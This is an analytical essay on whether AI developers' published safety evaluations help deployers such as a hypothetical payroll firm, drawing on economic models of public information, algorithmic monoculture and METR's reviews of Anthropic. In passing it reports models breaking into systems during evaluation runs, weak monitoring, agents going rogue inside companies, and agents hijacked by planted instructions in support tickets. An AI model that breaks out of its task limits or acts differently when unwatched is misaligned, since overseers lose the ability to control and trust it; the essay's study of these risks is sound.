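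A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought GPT-4o and o1 about equally dangerous, and the refusals alone would not have distinguished o1 from Gemini, which scored far lower on knowledge. The team called this a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation. They had found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that companies rarely tested models both before and after safety mitigations and often published results too vague to inform policy.

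The same score can mean different things to different deployers because of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, like the 5.1 pair, are one underlying model with stronger safeguards on Fable, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Anthropic also notes that cyber evaluations normally run without the safeguards that ship with released models. A security company with access to Mythos can read such a score as a fair guide to what it is getting. For the payroll firm, which would use Fable, the score is closer to a worst case, roughly what an attacker could do if every filter failed. The score doesn't measure how often the filters fail, or how often they would stop the firm's own engineers from fixing a security hole. The firm can count those wrongful refusals itself during its trial.

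The Chinese developer Moonshot built a safeguard into Kimi K3.1 Pro itself by removing material on cyberattacks when it trained the model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Since there is no separate filter to switch off, the 81% describes the model that customers receive. But Moonshot has since released the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can train it further. Bowen and colleagues list such retraining among the ways to get around a safeguard. For a deployer worried about attackers, 81% is therefore not a reliable upper limit, and 90.5% may be a better guess at what a determined group could restore.

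### What METR accepted, and what the public could not check

METR's autumn reviews of Anthropic are the best available evidence on how much accuracy is lost between a developer's internal files and what it publishes. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right about the methods, the rating carries little information, because Anthropic might well have published "low" even if the risk had been higher.

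The reviewers had also read examples in the internal report that the public version left out, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Morris and Shin assume that the errors in a public signal average out to zero, but omissions like these can bias it. If redactions tend to remove unflattering examples, deployers who take the report at face value will trust the model too much. They could correct for this bias if they knew its size, but they would need the redacted text to work that out. One case doesn't establish a pattern, and companies also redact things that would make them look good.

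METR's November reviews dealt with AI's contribution to Anthropic's own research. In August the company had told the public that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares that with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but Anthropic left out the uncertainty that readers needed to judge whether the July models had crossed its early-warning threshold, which METR thought plausible.

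METR's own estimate was imprecise. Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with staff. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves. In its main analysis, scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

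Publishing everything probably would not have settled the matter. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to put it together. Full publication would still have let outsiders check METR's reading. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that readers should have to trust evaluators' honesty but not their judgment on hard scientific questions. She also thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

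Evaluations can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of AI agents going rogue inside those companies. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies held back nothing important to METR's conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, since a method for speeding up research is worth more to a competitor than an account of how a company monitors its agents. If so, redaction for commercial reasons should hide less of the results that the payroll firm needs, which are mostly about how a model behaves at work. Redaction to prevent misuse will still hide details of cyberattacks and biology.

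### Partial counts and old results

Accurate figures can mislead if the developer publishes only some of them. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument no longer holds once the unreleased models are included, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Unreleased models can be well ahead of released ones. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8% on one research test, against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

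Incident counts depend on where the developer looks. In July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three of the four break-ins described above. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained the fourth. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them for a closer check, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Anyone who relied on the July disclosure would have undercounted the break-ins by a quarter. The outside review seems to have helped correct the count, even though METR was not looking for a missing incident. Publishing and review can therefore raise α as well as report it.

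Published results also lose precision as developers change their models. Suppose a card starts out as precise as the payroll firm's trial, with an error variance of 1, and each month of updates to the model and its safeguards adds another 0.5. After two months the card is half as precise as the trial and, with r at 0.75, having it is no better than having none. The firm can rerun its trial on the new version for about $2,000 in computing, but the card stays out of date until the developer issues a new one.

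### What the firm knows better, and what it can't find out

The payroll firm knows who its users are, which passwords the agent holds, what the codebase looks like and what went wrong last month. A system card includes none of this information, which can matter more than everything the card does include. For example, the firm loses an hour if the agent deletes a test database, but the same mistake could put it out of business if the agent has a password to the live system.

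The firm knows much less about rare incidents. At 5,000 completions a month, it runs 60,000 a year. After a year without a serious incident, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 20,000 completions. A rate of one in a million would still be alarming if the incident were a leak of every customer's bank details, but the firm could not realistically detect a rate that low.

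Experience with a deployed model is much more informative when someone pools it across deployers. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It agreed partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence no single deployer could have supplied.

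Severe misuse is even harder to detect. Someone who wants help with a pathogen may try the payroll firm's help window once and leave, which would look like one odd conversation. A developer has a better chance of noticing the same person trying ten products built on its model, although an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's filters shows that developers miss things too. An intelligence agency may also have classified information that a criminal group is using a particular model against payroll companies, and neither the firm's trial nor the card will include it.

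No measurement settles how α compares with β on each of these questions, but the payroll firm might reasonably judge them as follows.

| What the firm wants to know | Which evidence is probably more precise | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Could a user get serious help with a biological weapon? | Published | The firm can't run a meaningful test |
| How good is the model at breaking into defended networks? | Published | Testing takes rare skills and a realistic target |
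| Does it do something disastrous once in a million tasks? | Published, though still weak | The firm has too few tasks to see it |
| Will it damage the firm's own code or data? | The firm's trial | Published tests use other code and other permissions |
| Can a planted instruction in a support ticket hijack it? | The firm's red-teaming, if the testers are skilled | The answer depends on the tools and passwords the agent has |
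| How often will the filters block legitimate work? | The firm's trial | The firm has the actual requests |
| Would it act against its instructions if it thought nobody was watching? | Neither | Nobody has a settled way to measure it |

In the last row, α and β may both be close to zero. Their ratio still determines how the firm splits its attention, but the firm would be wiser to limit the agent's permissions than to look for a better estimate.

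### When the card and the trial share a mistake

The argument so far has treated the card's errors as independent of the trial's, but often they won't be. One outside partner built all the evaluations behind the four break-ins that Anthropic reported in September. If a deployer had hired the same partner to test its own system, those tests might have had the same misconfiguration.

Morris and Shin, with Hui Tong, worked through an example of shared error in their 2006 reply to Svensson. Put in terms of deployers, it goes like this. A popular coding benchmark makes models look better or worse than they are, and the size of that error is z. Each firm relies partly on the benchmark, so its private signal is

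xᵢ = θ + z/2 + εᵢ/2

The developer has two pieces of evidence. Its own benchmark result is θ + ωz, where ω measures how strongly the shared error z affects the benchmark, and an unrelated test gives θ + ε_c. The errors are independent, and each has variance 1. The coordination weight r is 0.5.

Take ω = 1. The two pieces of evidence are then equally precise, so the developer's best estimate of θ is their average, which has an error variance of 1/2. Alternatively, the developer could throw the benchmark result away and publish only the unrelated test, which has an error variance of 1. Publishing the best estimate looks obviously right, but it leads to worse decisions:

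| What the developer publishes | Error variance of the publication | Weight firms put on their own signal | Mean squared error of firms' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1 | 0.5 |
| Its best estimate | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.389 |
| Only the unrelated test | 1 | 4/7 | 0.347 |

With its minus sign, the last column is welfare: −0.389 for the best estimate and −0.347 for the noisier signal. Both beat silence.

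The best estimate does worse because its error is z/2 + ε_c/2, and each firm's own signal contains the same shared error, z/2. However a firm weights the two, z/2 remains in its choice and adds 0.25 to the mean squared error. The unrelated test contains none of z, so giving it weight reduces the shared error's contribution to about 0.08.

The wish to match explains only a small part of this gap. Firms with no interest in matching one another would have errors of 0.375 and 0.333, almost the same gap, so a deployer working alone would also prefer the noisier publication. If the developer published both results separately, the error at r = 0.5 would be 0.36. Firms could then partly correct for z, though they would still rely too heavily on the benchmark result because everyone else can see it.

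Svensson replied that ω = 1/2 would be a more sensible benchmark. A central bank would get this value if it averaged everybody's private signals, because the individual errors would cancel and leave θ + z/2. The best estimate then has an error variance of only 0.2. Firms ignore their own signals, which would only add noise to the published estimate, so the mean squared error is also 0.2, far better than 0.347. By the formula in the 2006 reply, the best estimate remains the better choice as long as ω is below about 0.8. Morris, Shin and Tong left open what value of ω would be reasonable.

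An AI developer could be on either side of 0.8. If it pools reports from thousands of customers, it is close to Svensson's case, and its summary will be worth more than any one customer's experience. If training has taught its model to do well on popular benchmarks, as Cotra fears, the developer's scores could contain more of the shared error than a deployer's trial.

The payroll firm can partly control how much its own tests add to the published score. Suppose it downloads the benchmark from the system card, runs it on Fable 5.2 and gets nearly the same score as Anthropic. The match is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because both scores contain the same z. With ω at 1, a firm that averaged the two signals as if they were independent would calculate an error variance of 0.25, but the true value is 0.375. Rerunning the benchmark does check that Anthropic reported the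 score correctly and that the firm has the same version of the model, but the firm needs to run old payroll jobs to get evidence about payroll work.

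## Why do deployers gain from matching each other, and does everyone else gain too?

In Morris and Shin's game, firms gain from matching only at one another's expense. Payroll vendors could have other reasons to use Fable 5.1 much as their competitors do, and some of those reasons would benefit society too. The balance between the reasons that benefit society and those that don't determines whether a vague system card does harm or is just less useful than a precise one.

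### Reasons to do what others do

An arrangement is cheaper to run when many deployers use it. If most payroll vendors let the model propose code changes for a person to approve, software companies will sell tools for reviewing those changes, and vendors can hire engineers who already know the tools. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, count this sharing of effort as an advantage of many organisations using the same AI systems. It makes vendors' choices complements, meaning that each vendor gains more from an arrangement when others choose it too. A vendor that adopts the common arrangement also lowers costs for the rest, for example by training an engineer who later joins a competitor, but it has no reason to count that benefit when choosing an arrangement.

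Safety fixes work in a similar way. Suppose a planted instruction in a support ticket hijacks one vendor's agent, and the vendor reports it to Anthropic. The repair protects every customer with the same set-up, while a firm with unusual permissions has to find its own flaws, so choices of set-up are complements here too. The exception is searching shared open-source libraries for holes, where firms' choices are substitutes.

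A firm may also follow the others to protect itself from blame. If its agent leaks customers' bank details, the customers' lawyers will ask what other vendors were doing. Courts in the US and England generally treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, though not as conclusive. This makes firms' choices complements, but most of the protection only shifts the loss to others, such as the customers whose details leaked. With audits, however, the firm's cost of being different is about the same as society's, because an auditor needs longer to check an unusual arrangement and charges the firm for the extra hours.

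Competition can make deployers' choices complements or substitutes. If a rival uses an overnight agent to update tax rules at half the price, a firm may have to do the same or lose customers, so the choices are complements. But once many vendors have automated the same service, its price has fallen and another vendor gains little by joining them, which makes the choices substitutes.

### Reasons to be different

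A criminal who learns to hijack one vendor's agent can try the same trick on every vendor with the same model and permissions, so the trick is worth more when more vendors share that setup. Each new user therefore adds a little to everyone else's danger, which makes the vendors' choices substitutes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, note that computer security researchers have long compared this with farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a field of identical plants. Popular systems also attract more people who look for flaws to fix, so the net danger could be smaller than the comparison suggests.

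A faulty update, like an attack, can stop every vendor's agent on the same night. Customers then can't move to another vendor, and the engineers who could help are all busy. A vendor might dislike failing with the others because help is scarce, which would make the vendors' choices substitutes, or mind it less because its customers have nowhere else to go, which would make those choices complements. Either way, employees waiting for their wages are clearly worse off if ten vendors fail together than if they fail in different months.

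### What matching is worth to society

Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, showed how to compare the private and social value of matching. They keep the quadratic payoffs and normally distributed errors of Morris and Shin's game but let firms affect one another in many more ways. In their model, r is how much a firm changes its action when it expects the average action to change by one unit. When r is negative, firms prefer to differ.

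They then consider a planner who can tell every firm how to weigh its evidence but can't pass one firm's trial results to another. The planner's instructions have the same effect as giving firms a different r, called r*, the socially optimal coordination weight.

Angeletos and Pavan find r* by splitting a firm's error into two parts. The common error, ā − θ, is how far the average firm is from the right level. The rest, aᵢ − ā, is how far this firm is from the average. The error is entirely common if all vendors are two levels too permissive, and entirely due to differences if half are two levels too high and half are two levels too low. As long as firms would choose the right level if they knew θ, society's loss is a weighted sum of the variances of these two parts, and 1 − r* is the weight on common error divided by the weight on differences. The two count equally when r* is 0, while common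 error counts half as much as differences when r* is 0.5 and twice as much when r* is −1.

The accuracy and commonality of firms' information also matter separately. Accuracy is the precision of a firm's best estimate of θ, which is α + β here. Commonality is the correlation between different firms' errors in those estimates, which is α/(α + β). Suppose the card and the trial each have a precision of 1, so accuracy is 2 and commonality is one half. Doubling the precision of either one raises accuracy to 3, but doubling the card's precision raises commonality to two-thirds, while doubling the trial's lowers it to one-third. Angeletos and Pavan prove that greater accuracy always helps when firms would choose correctly with full information. In that case, a better card can do harm only by making firms' errors more alike.

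Two games with identical behaviour show how much r* matters. In Angeletos and Pavan's 2006 draft of *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, each firm loses (1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² + r(aᵢ − ā)². Its best reply, and so its use of the card and the trial, is the same as in Morris and Shin's beauty contest. But in this game, as with audit fees, a firm's loss from standing apart is not a competitor's gain. Here r* equals r, whereas in the beauty contest it is 0, and more information of either kind always helps in this game. With r at 0.75 and a card one-eighth as precise as the trial, publication multiplies society's loss by 1.33 in the beauty contest and by 0.67 in the other game.

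More matching than firms choose may be better for society. In Angeletos and Pavan's investment example, each unit a firm invests returns (1 − g)θ + gā, where g is between 0 and one half, and investing aᵢ costs aᵢ²/2. The return rises with what others invest, as it does when vendors build up shared tools and skills. In this example r is g but r* is 2g, because firms ignore how their own investment raises other firms' returns. With g at 0.25 and θ at 4, fully informed firms would each invest 4, though 6 would be best for all of them. Firms give the card more weight than its precision warrants, and society would gain if they gave it even more. Publication always helps in this example.

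Hellwig (2005), in *Heterogeneous Information and the Welfare Effects of Public Information Disclosures*, found the same for firms that set prices without knowing exactly how much money is in circulation. When prices differ only because firms have different information, the economy wastes resources, and firms don't bear the full loss. Public announcements always raise welfare in Hellwig's model, while better private information can lower it. Hellwig adds that judging any real case may require careful modelling of who gains and loses. Nobody appears to have done this for AI deployers.

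### When a better card does harm

Angeletos and Pavan's framework nevertheless gives thresholds that anyone can apply to a guess about r*. In the equilibrium of Morris and Shin's game, the variance of the common error is α/[α + β(1 − r)]², and the variance of the differences is β(1 − r)²/[α + β(1 − r)]². If common error counts 1 − r* times as much as differences, society's loss is

[(1 − r*)α + β(1 − r)²]/[α + β(1 − r)]²

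With r* at 0, this is the mean squared error from Morris and Shin's game. The rate at which the loss changes with α is

[(1 − r)(2r − 1 − r*)β − (1 − r*)α]/[α + β(1 − r)]³

Making the card slightly more precise therefore does harm when α/β is below (1 − r)(2r − 1 − r*)/(1 − r*). Without a card the loss is 1/β, so publishing one is better than not publishing when α/β is above 2r − 1 − r*. Angeletos and Pavan don't state either threshold in this form, but the first agrees with a derivative in the proofs of their 2006 draft.

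The table sets r at 0.75 and β at 1, so the loss under silence is 1.

| r* | More precision does harm if α is below | Publishing is better than silence if α is above | Loss if the card is as precise as the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 3/16 | 3/2 | 1.32 |

In the top row, firms want to match each other more than is best for society, but a better card still never does harm. A better card can do harm only when r* is below 2r − 1, which is 0.5 here.

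Suppose a fraction s of the gain from matching comes from competitors' losses and the rest is a real saving, such as lower audit fees. Averaging the payoffs then gives common error a weight of 1 − r and differences between firms a weight of 1 − sr, so a better card can do harm only if sr is above one half. If r is 0.75, harm is possible only when more than two-thirds of the gain comes from competitors' losses. If at least half of the gain is real, a better card never does harm, however strongly firms want to match. Morris and Shin's result therefore looks like a special case, at least when nobody outside the industry suffers from its mistakes.

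The bottom row of the table adds those outsiders to the pure beauty contest, on the assumption that customers and their employees together lose as much from the common error as the vendors do. This doubles the weight on common error and lowers r* to −1. The card must then be 50% more precise than the firm's own trial before publishing it does as well as withholding it, so Svensson's reassurance that a card as precise as the trial is always worth publishing no longer holds.

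Large enough losses to outsiders can make publication harmful even if firms have no wish to match. With r at 0, the thresholds are positive whenever r* is below −1. Suppose outsiders lose three times as much from a common error as deployers do, so that it counts four times and r* is −3. The card and the trial both have a precision of 1. Publishing the card halves each firm's mean squared error, from 1 to 0.5. But half of the remaining error is now common to all firms, and society's loss rises from 1 to 1.25. Every firm is right to read the card, and every firm becomes more accurate. Society still loses, because independent mistakes that used to cancel out have become shared ones. The card would need twice the trial's precision to be worth publishing. (This compares publication with a world in which deployers have no shared information at all, and Svensson's objection to that comparison applies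 here too.)

If firms prefer to differ, r is negative, and r* has to be even lower before a better card does harm. At r = −0.5, r* would have to be below −2. Firms that want to differ already rely on their own trials, which limits how much a card can align them. Criminals' attraction to popular models makes a shared error more harmful, but it also gives firms a reason to avoid one, so it isn't by itself an argument against publishing.

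All these thresholds assume that firms would choose the best level for society if they knew θ. But firms that don't bear all the harm they cause may choose too high a level even when they know θ. If they overshoot by the same amount however dangerous the model is, the thresholds stay the same. The thresholds no longer hold if firms respond too strongly to what they learn. In one of Angeletos and Pavan's examples, part of the return on an activity comes at other people's expense. If other people's losses exceed half of that part, any information about the return lowers welfare, whether public or private. For example, a test might show that a model is unusually good at talking customers out of refunds. Vendors would then use it more, and most of their gain would come at their customers' expense.

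Competition between vendors can also have this effect. Angeletos and Pavan find that a more precise public signal can lower the industry's total profit when firms compete by choosing quantities, but only if r is below −1. It always raises total profit when firms compete by choosing prices. Both results leave out customers, who may well prefer the outcome with lower vendor profits.

### When everyone relies on the same model

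Kleinberg and Raghavan's paper began the formal study of algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on one algorithm. It shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the organisations have no wish to match each other and nothing fails suddenly. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can get its list from its own recruiter or from an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. Under mild conditions on the errors, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if both used recruiters.

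The reason is that when both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas an independent list would give it a fresh first choice. If the algorithm were no more accurate than a recruiter, the firm would prefer the independent list. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually becomes just willing to give up that independence. By then its rival has already switched, and a rival with a better list leaves weaker candidates behind. Both firms are worse off than before the algorithm existed, but neither can gain by switching back to a recruiter on its own.

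Payroll vendors could end up in the same position if they all used Fable 5.1 to search the same open-source library for security holes. Copies of the same model will tend to find the same holes first, so the tenth vendor to search might learn more from a weaker tool that looks in different places.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that this kind of loss is limited. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.) With any number of firms and sources of advice, the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice what firms get by each choosing for themselves. The people hired in the best arrangement have some total value. If firms choosing for themselves hire people who account for at least half of that value, the bound holds. Otherwise, more than half of it is still available, and some firm could gain by switching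 its source of advice, which contradicts the assumption that every firm has already made its best choice.

They call the result reassuring, and it probably is for hiring. But it depends on each source being more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly, and the guarantee weakens as advice becomes more biased. The result also assumes that every hire is worth at least zero. An agent with the password to a payroll database can be worth much less than zero, so we can learn little from the bound about dangerous failures.

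Vendors could use different models instead, but the benefit is limited because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly known connection.

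Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "outcome homogenisation" for cases like this, in which the same people do badly wherever they go.

Comparing models' agreement with random choice exaggerates the problem, however. Good recruiters also agree about weak applicants, and careful students often choose the same tempting wrong answer. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any measurement of excess agreement depends on what one assumes independent answers would look like, and on which models and questions one compares. The finding that better models make more similar mistakes is harder to dismiss, since it comes from comparing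 models with one another. But the models in Kim's study are now old, and someone would have to repeat it to know whether the pattern holds for current ones.

Copies of a single model agree even more. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of AI agents forecasting in a market, reports a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of two copies. At that correlation, ten copies are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. A market of ten honest copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

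If the payroll firm has ten copies of Fable 5.1 review its trial, it should count them as little more than one reviewer. It should also be wary of having one Claude model grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging weaker models overrates them, particularly those from its own company, because it marks their wrong answers correct when it makes the same mistakes. If every vendor grades its trials this way, the trials will share errors, and firms will make some of the same mistakes even if nobody publishes a card.

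Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend sharing on the grounds that a single system can contain variety. All the different algorithms could be combined into one ensemble that everybody uses, and it would perform at least as well as the separate algorithms, often better. For deployers, the equivalent would be a published assessment that pools many vendors' trials, which makes sharing safer only if the trials are really different. Ten independent trials would be ten times as precise as one, far above the threshold of 1.5 for r* = −1. Ten trials with errors correlated at 0.68 would be only 1.4 times as precise, just below the threshold. The comparison is rough because the threshold assumes that the card and the trials have unrelated errors.

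### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic's customers all lost service at the same time in June 2026, less than two weeks after Fable 5 went on sale. On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign national, including those in the US and Anthropic's own employees. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said it had no choice but to disable both models for everyone. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions". The restrictions ended on June 30, and by July 1 Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

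The best account of how this affected customers is Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director who now runs an advisory firm, said many companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and the halt would cut this work short. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, writing that it had taken the best models away from defenders and created uncertainty in the market. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

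Bloomberg Government describes frustration and interrupted security work, but no customer whose main business stopped. That is weak evidence that common dependence is harmless, because few companies could have moved critical work to such a new model, and Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. A vendor that could switch its agent back to Opus 4.8 lost some capability and perhaps a few days of engineering. The same order two years later, applied to every model from one developer, could do much more harm.

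A second supplier might not have been much protection. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A vendor with the newest model from each company could have had trouble with both, while one with an older model in reserve could have carried on. The firm's own trial would not have warned it of this risk either, because trials and capability tests measure what a model does, not what a government might do about it.

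### Which reasons make society want more matching?

The withdrawal and the studies of correlated errors both concern shared failure. The other reasons for matching or differing rely more on argument. The classification below is a judgment about each reason on its own.

| Reason | Deployers' choices | r* compared with r | Evidence that would show its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tools and skills | Complements | Above | Set-up costs for early and late adopters |
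| Fixes for a common set-up | Complements | Above | Repair times for common and unusual set-ups |
| Cheaper audits | Complements | About equal | Auditors' fees |
| Protection from blame | Complements | Below | Court judgments and insurance claims after incidents |
| Keeping up with rivals | Complements | Below, if vendors only take customers from each other | Prices and customer numbers after one vendor automates |
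| Searching the same code for holes | Substitutes | Unclear | Overlap between the holes that vendors report |
| Appeal to attackers | Substitutes | Probably below | Successful attacks per deployment, by how common the set-up is |
| Shared failure | Either | Below | Customers' losses when one vendor fails and when many do |

A deployer faces all of these at once, and r and r* reflect their combined effect. The mix will vary by industry and type of danger. For a vendor that lets the model suggest code, the main effects may be cheaper tools and quicker fixes, in which case even a fairly poor card is worth publishing. For a vendor that runs agents overnight with passwords to live systems, blame and shared failure matter more, and r* could easily be negative. Data on customers' losses would be especially useful, because the case for withholding an imprecise card from these deployers depends heavily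 on how much worse it is for outsiders when many vendors make the same mistake.

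## Does publication lead deployers to test less for themselves?

The calculations so far have held β fixed, as though the payroll firm would run the same trial whatever Anthropic published. But the firm pays for its trial and gets the system card free. If the card already provides some of the information the firm needs, the firm may rerun 400 old programming jobs instead of 800, or skip the trial. Economists call this crowding out. In the simplest model, deployers always save more on testing than they lose in accuracy, but their customers lose accuracy without sharing the savings.

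### How much testing is worth paying for

*The Social Value of Public Information with Costly Information Acquisition* (Colombo and Femminis, 2007) adds an earlier stage to Morris and Shin's game. In this stage, each firm learns how precise the card will be, then buys private precision at a constant price of c per unit. The firm then sees the evidence and chooses a level of use.

A constant price per unit of precision suits a trial on old jobs, since each extra job uses about the same number of tokens and adds about the same precision. The price, c, is in the same units as the firm's payoff, so it measures the cost of testing relative to what is at stake. A firm with more to lose from a wrong choice has a lower c.

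The firm gives its trial a weight of κ, so the noise in the trial adds κ²/β to its expected loss. (The noise pushes the firm away from θ, which counts 1 − r, and away from the other firms, which counts r, and these add up to one.) Making the trial slightly more precise reduces the loss at the rate κ²/β². The firm keeps adding jobs until this rate has fallen to c, at which point κ/β equals √c. In Morris and Shin's equilibrium κ/β is (1 − r)/[α + β(1 − r)], so

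β = 1/√c − α/(1 − r)

If the right-hand side is negative, the firm doesn't test at all. Each unit of public precision reduces private precision by 1/(1 − r) units, or four units when r is 0.75.

In the table, r is 0.75, c is 0.25, and a trial on 400 old jobs again counts as having a precision of 1. The last column is each firm's testing costs plus (1 − r) times the mean squared error.

| Precision of the card (α) | Private precision (β) | Old jobs each firm runs | Mean squared error | Firm's total loss |
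|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 800 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 400 | 1.25 | 0.5625 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

In the second row, a card worth 100 jobs as evidence leads the firm to run 400 fewer jobs in its own trial. If the firm did not want to match the others, it would run only 100 fewer and end up exactly as accurate as before. Because it does want to match them, it would cut its trial to 500 jobs even if its rivals still ran 800, since they have all read the card and none of them will see its trial. But the rivals also cut their trials and rely more on the card, which makes the card a better guide to what they will do, and everyone ends up at 400. Testing decisions are complements in this model, so a firm has less reason to test when others test less.

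### Why deployers still gain

The firm's total loss falls with each row of the table. Between the first and second rows, the firm saves 0.25 on testing and loses about 0.19 through worse decisions. Colombo and Femminis prove that more precise public information lowers the total loss for any r. While firms still test, each extra unit of public precision raises their payoff by exactly c. Once they have stopped testing, a better card still helps them because it is their only evidence.

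Deployers can gain from being less accurate partly because, without a card, they test more than is good for them as a group. A better trial brings a firm closer both to θ and to the other firms. In the beauty contest, a firm that gets closer to the others gains while its rivals lose. With no card, each firm runs 800 jobs, but the industry's combined loss would be lowest if each ran 400.

Colombo and Femminis require that an extra unit of public precision cost no more than an extra unit of private precision. A developer should meet this condition easily, because one card serves every deployer. If the tests behind a card cost $10 million and 100,000 deployers read it, the cost is $100 per deployer. The condition is also stricter than necessary for a publisher willing to replace private testing completely. With r at 0.75 and no other public information, under their formulas, doing so is still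 better even if public precision costs each firm up to about 1.56 times as much as private precision.

### When mistakes hurt outsiders

The payroll firm's customers, and the employees waiting for their wages, save nothing when the firm runs fewer trial jobs, so only the column of errors matters to them. The mean squared error quadruples as the card's precision rises from 0 to 0.5, and returns to its starting value only when the card is as precise as the 800-job trial it replaced.

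Most of this damage comes from firms testing less. If a large customer required every vendor to keep running 800 trial jobs, a card with a precision of 0.25 would raise the error from 0.5 to 0.67, only because firms would give the card too much weight. When firms can cut their trials, the error rises to 1.25.

Substituting the formula for β into the mean squared error gives

√c + crα/(1 − r)²

for as long as firms still test. Colombo and Femminis leave outsiders out of their model, so what follows is an extension of it and not a published result. Suppose that outsiders lose k for each unit of mean squared error and that deployers ignore this loss. Suppose also that the firms are identical, testing has a constant price, and publication costs nothing. Another unit of public precision then saves each deployer c and costs outsiders kcr/(1 − r)². Publication lowers total welfare when k is above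 (1 − r)²/r, which is about 0.083 at r = 0.75.

That threshold is low. Deployers themselves lose 1 − r, or 0.25, per unit of squared error, so outsiders need to lose only a third as much as deployers from a wrong choice. They need to lose as much as deployers if r is 0.5, and only a ninth as much if r is 0.9. The price of testing doesn't affect the threshold, because it raises the saving and the harm in the same proportion.

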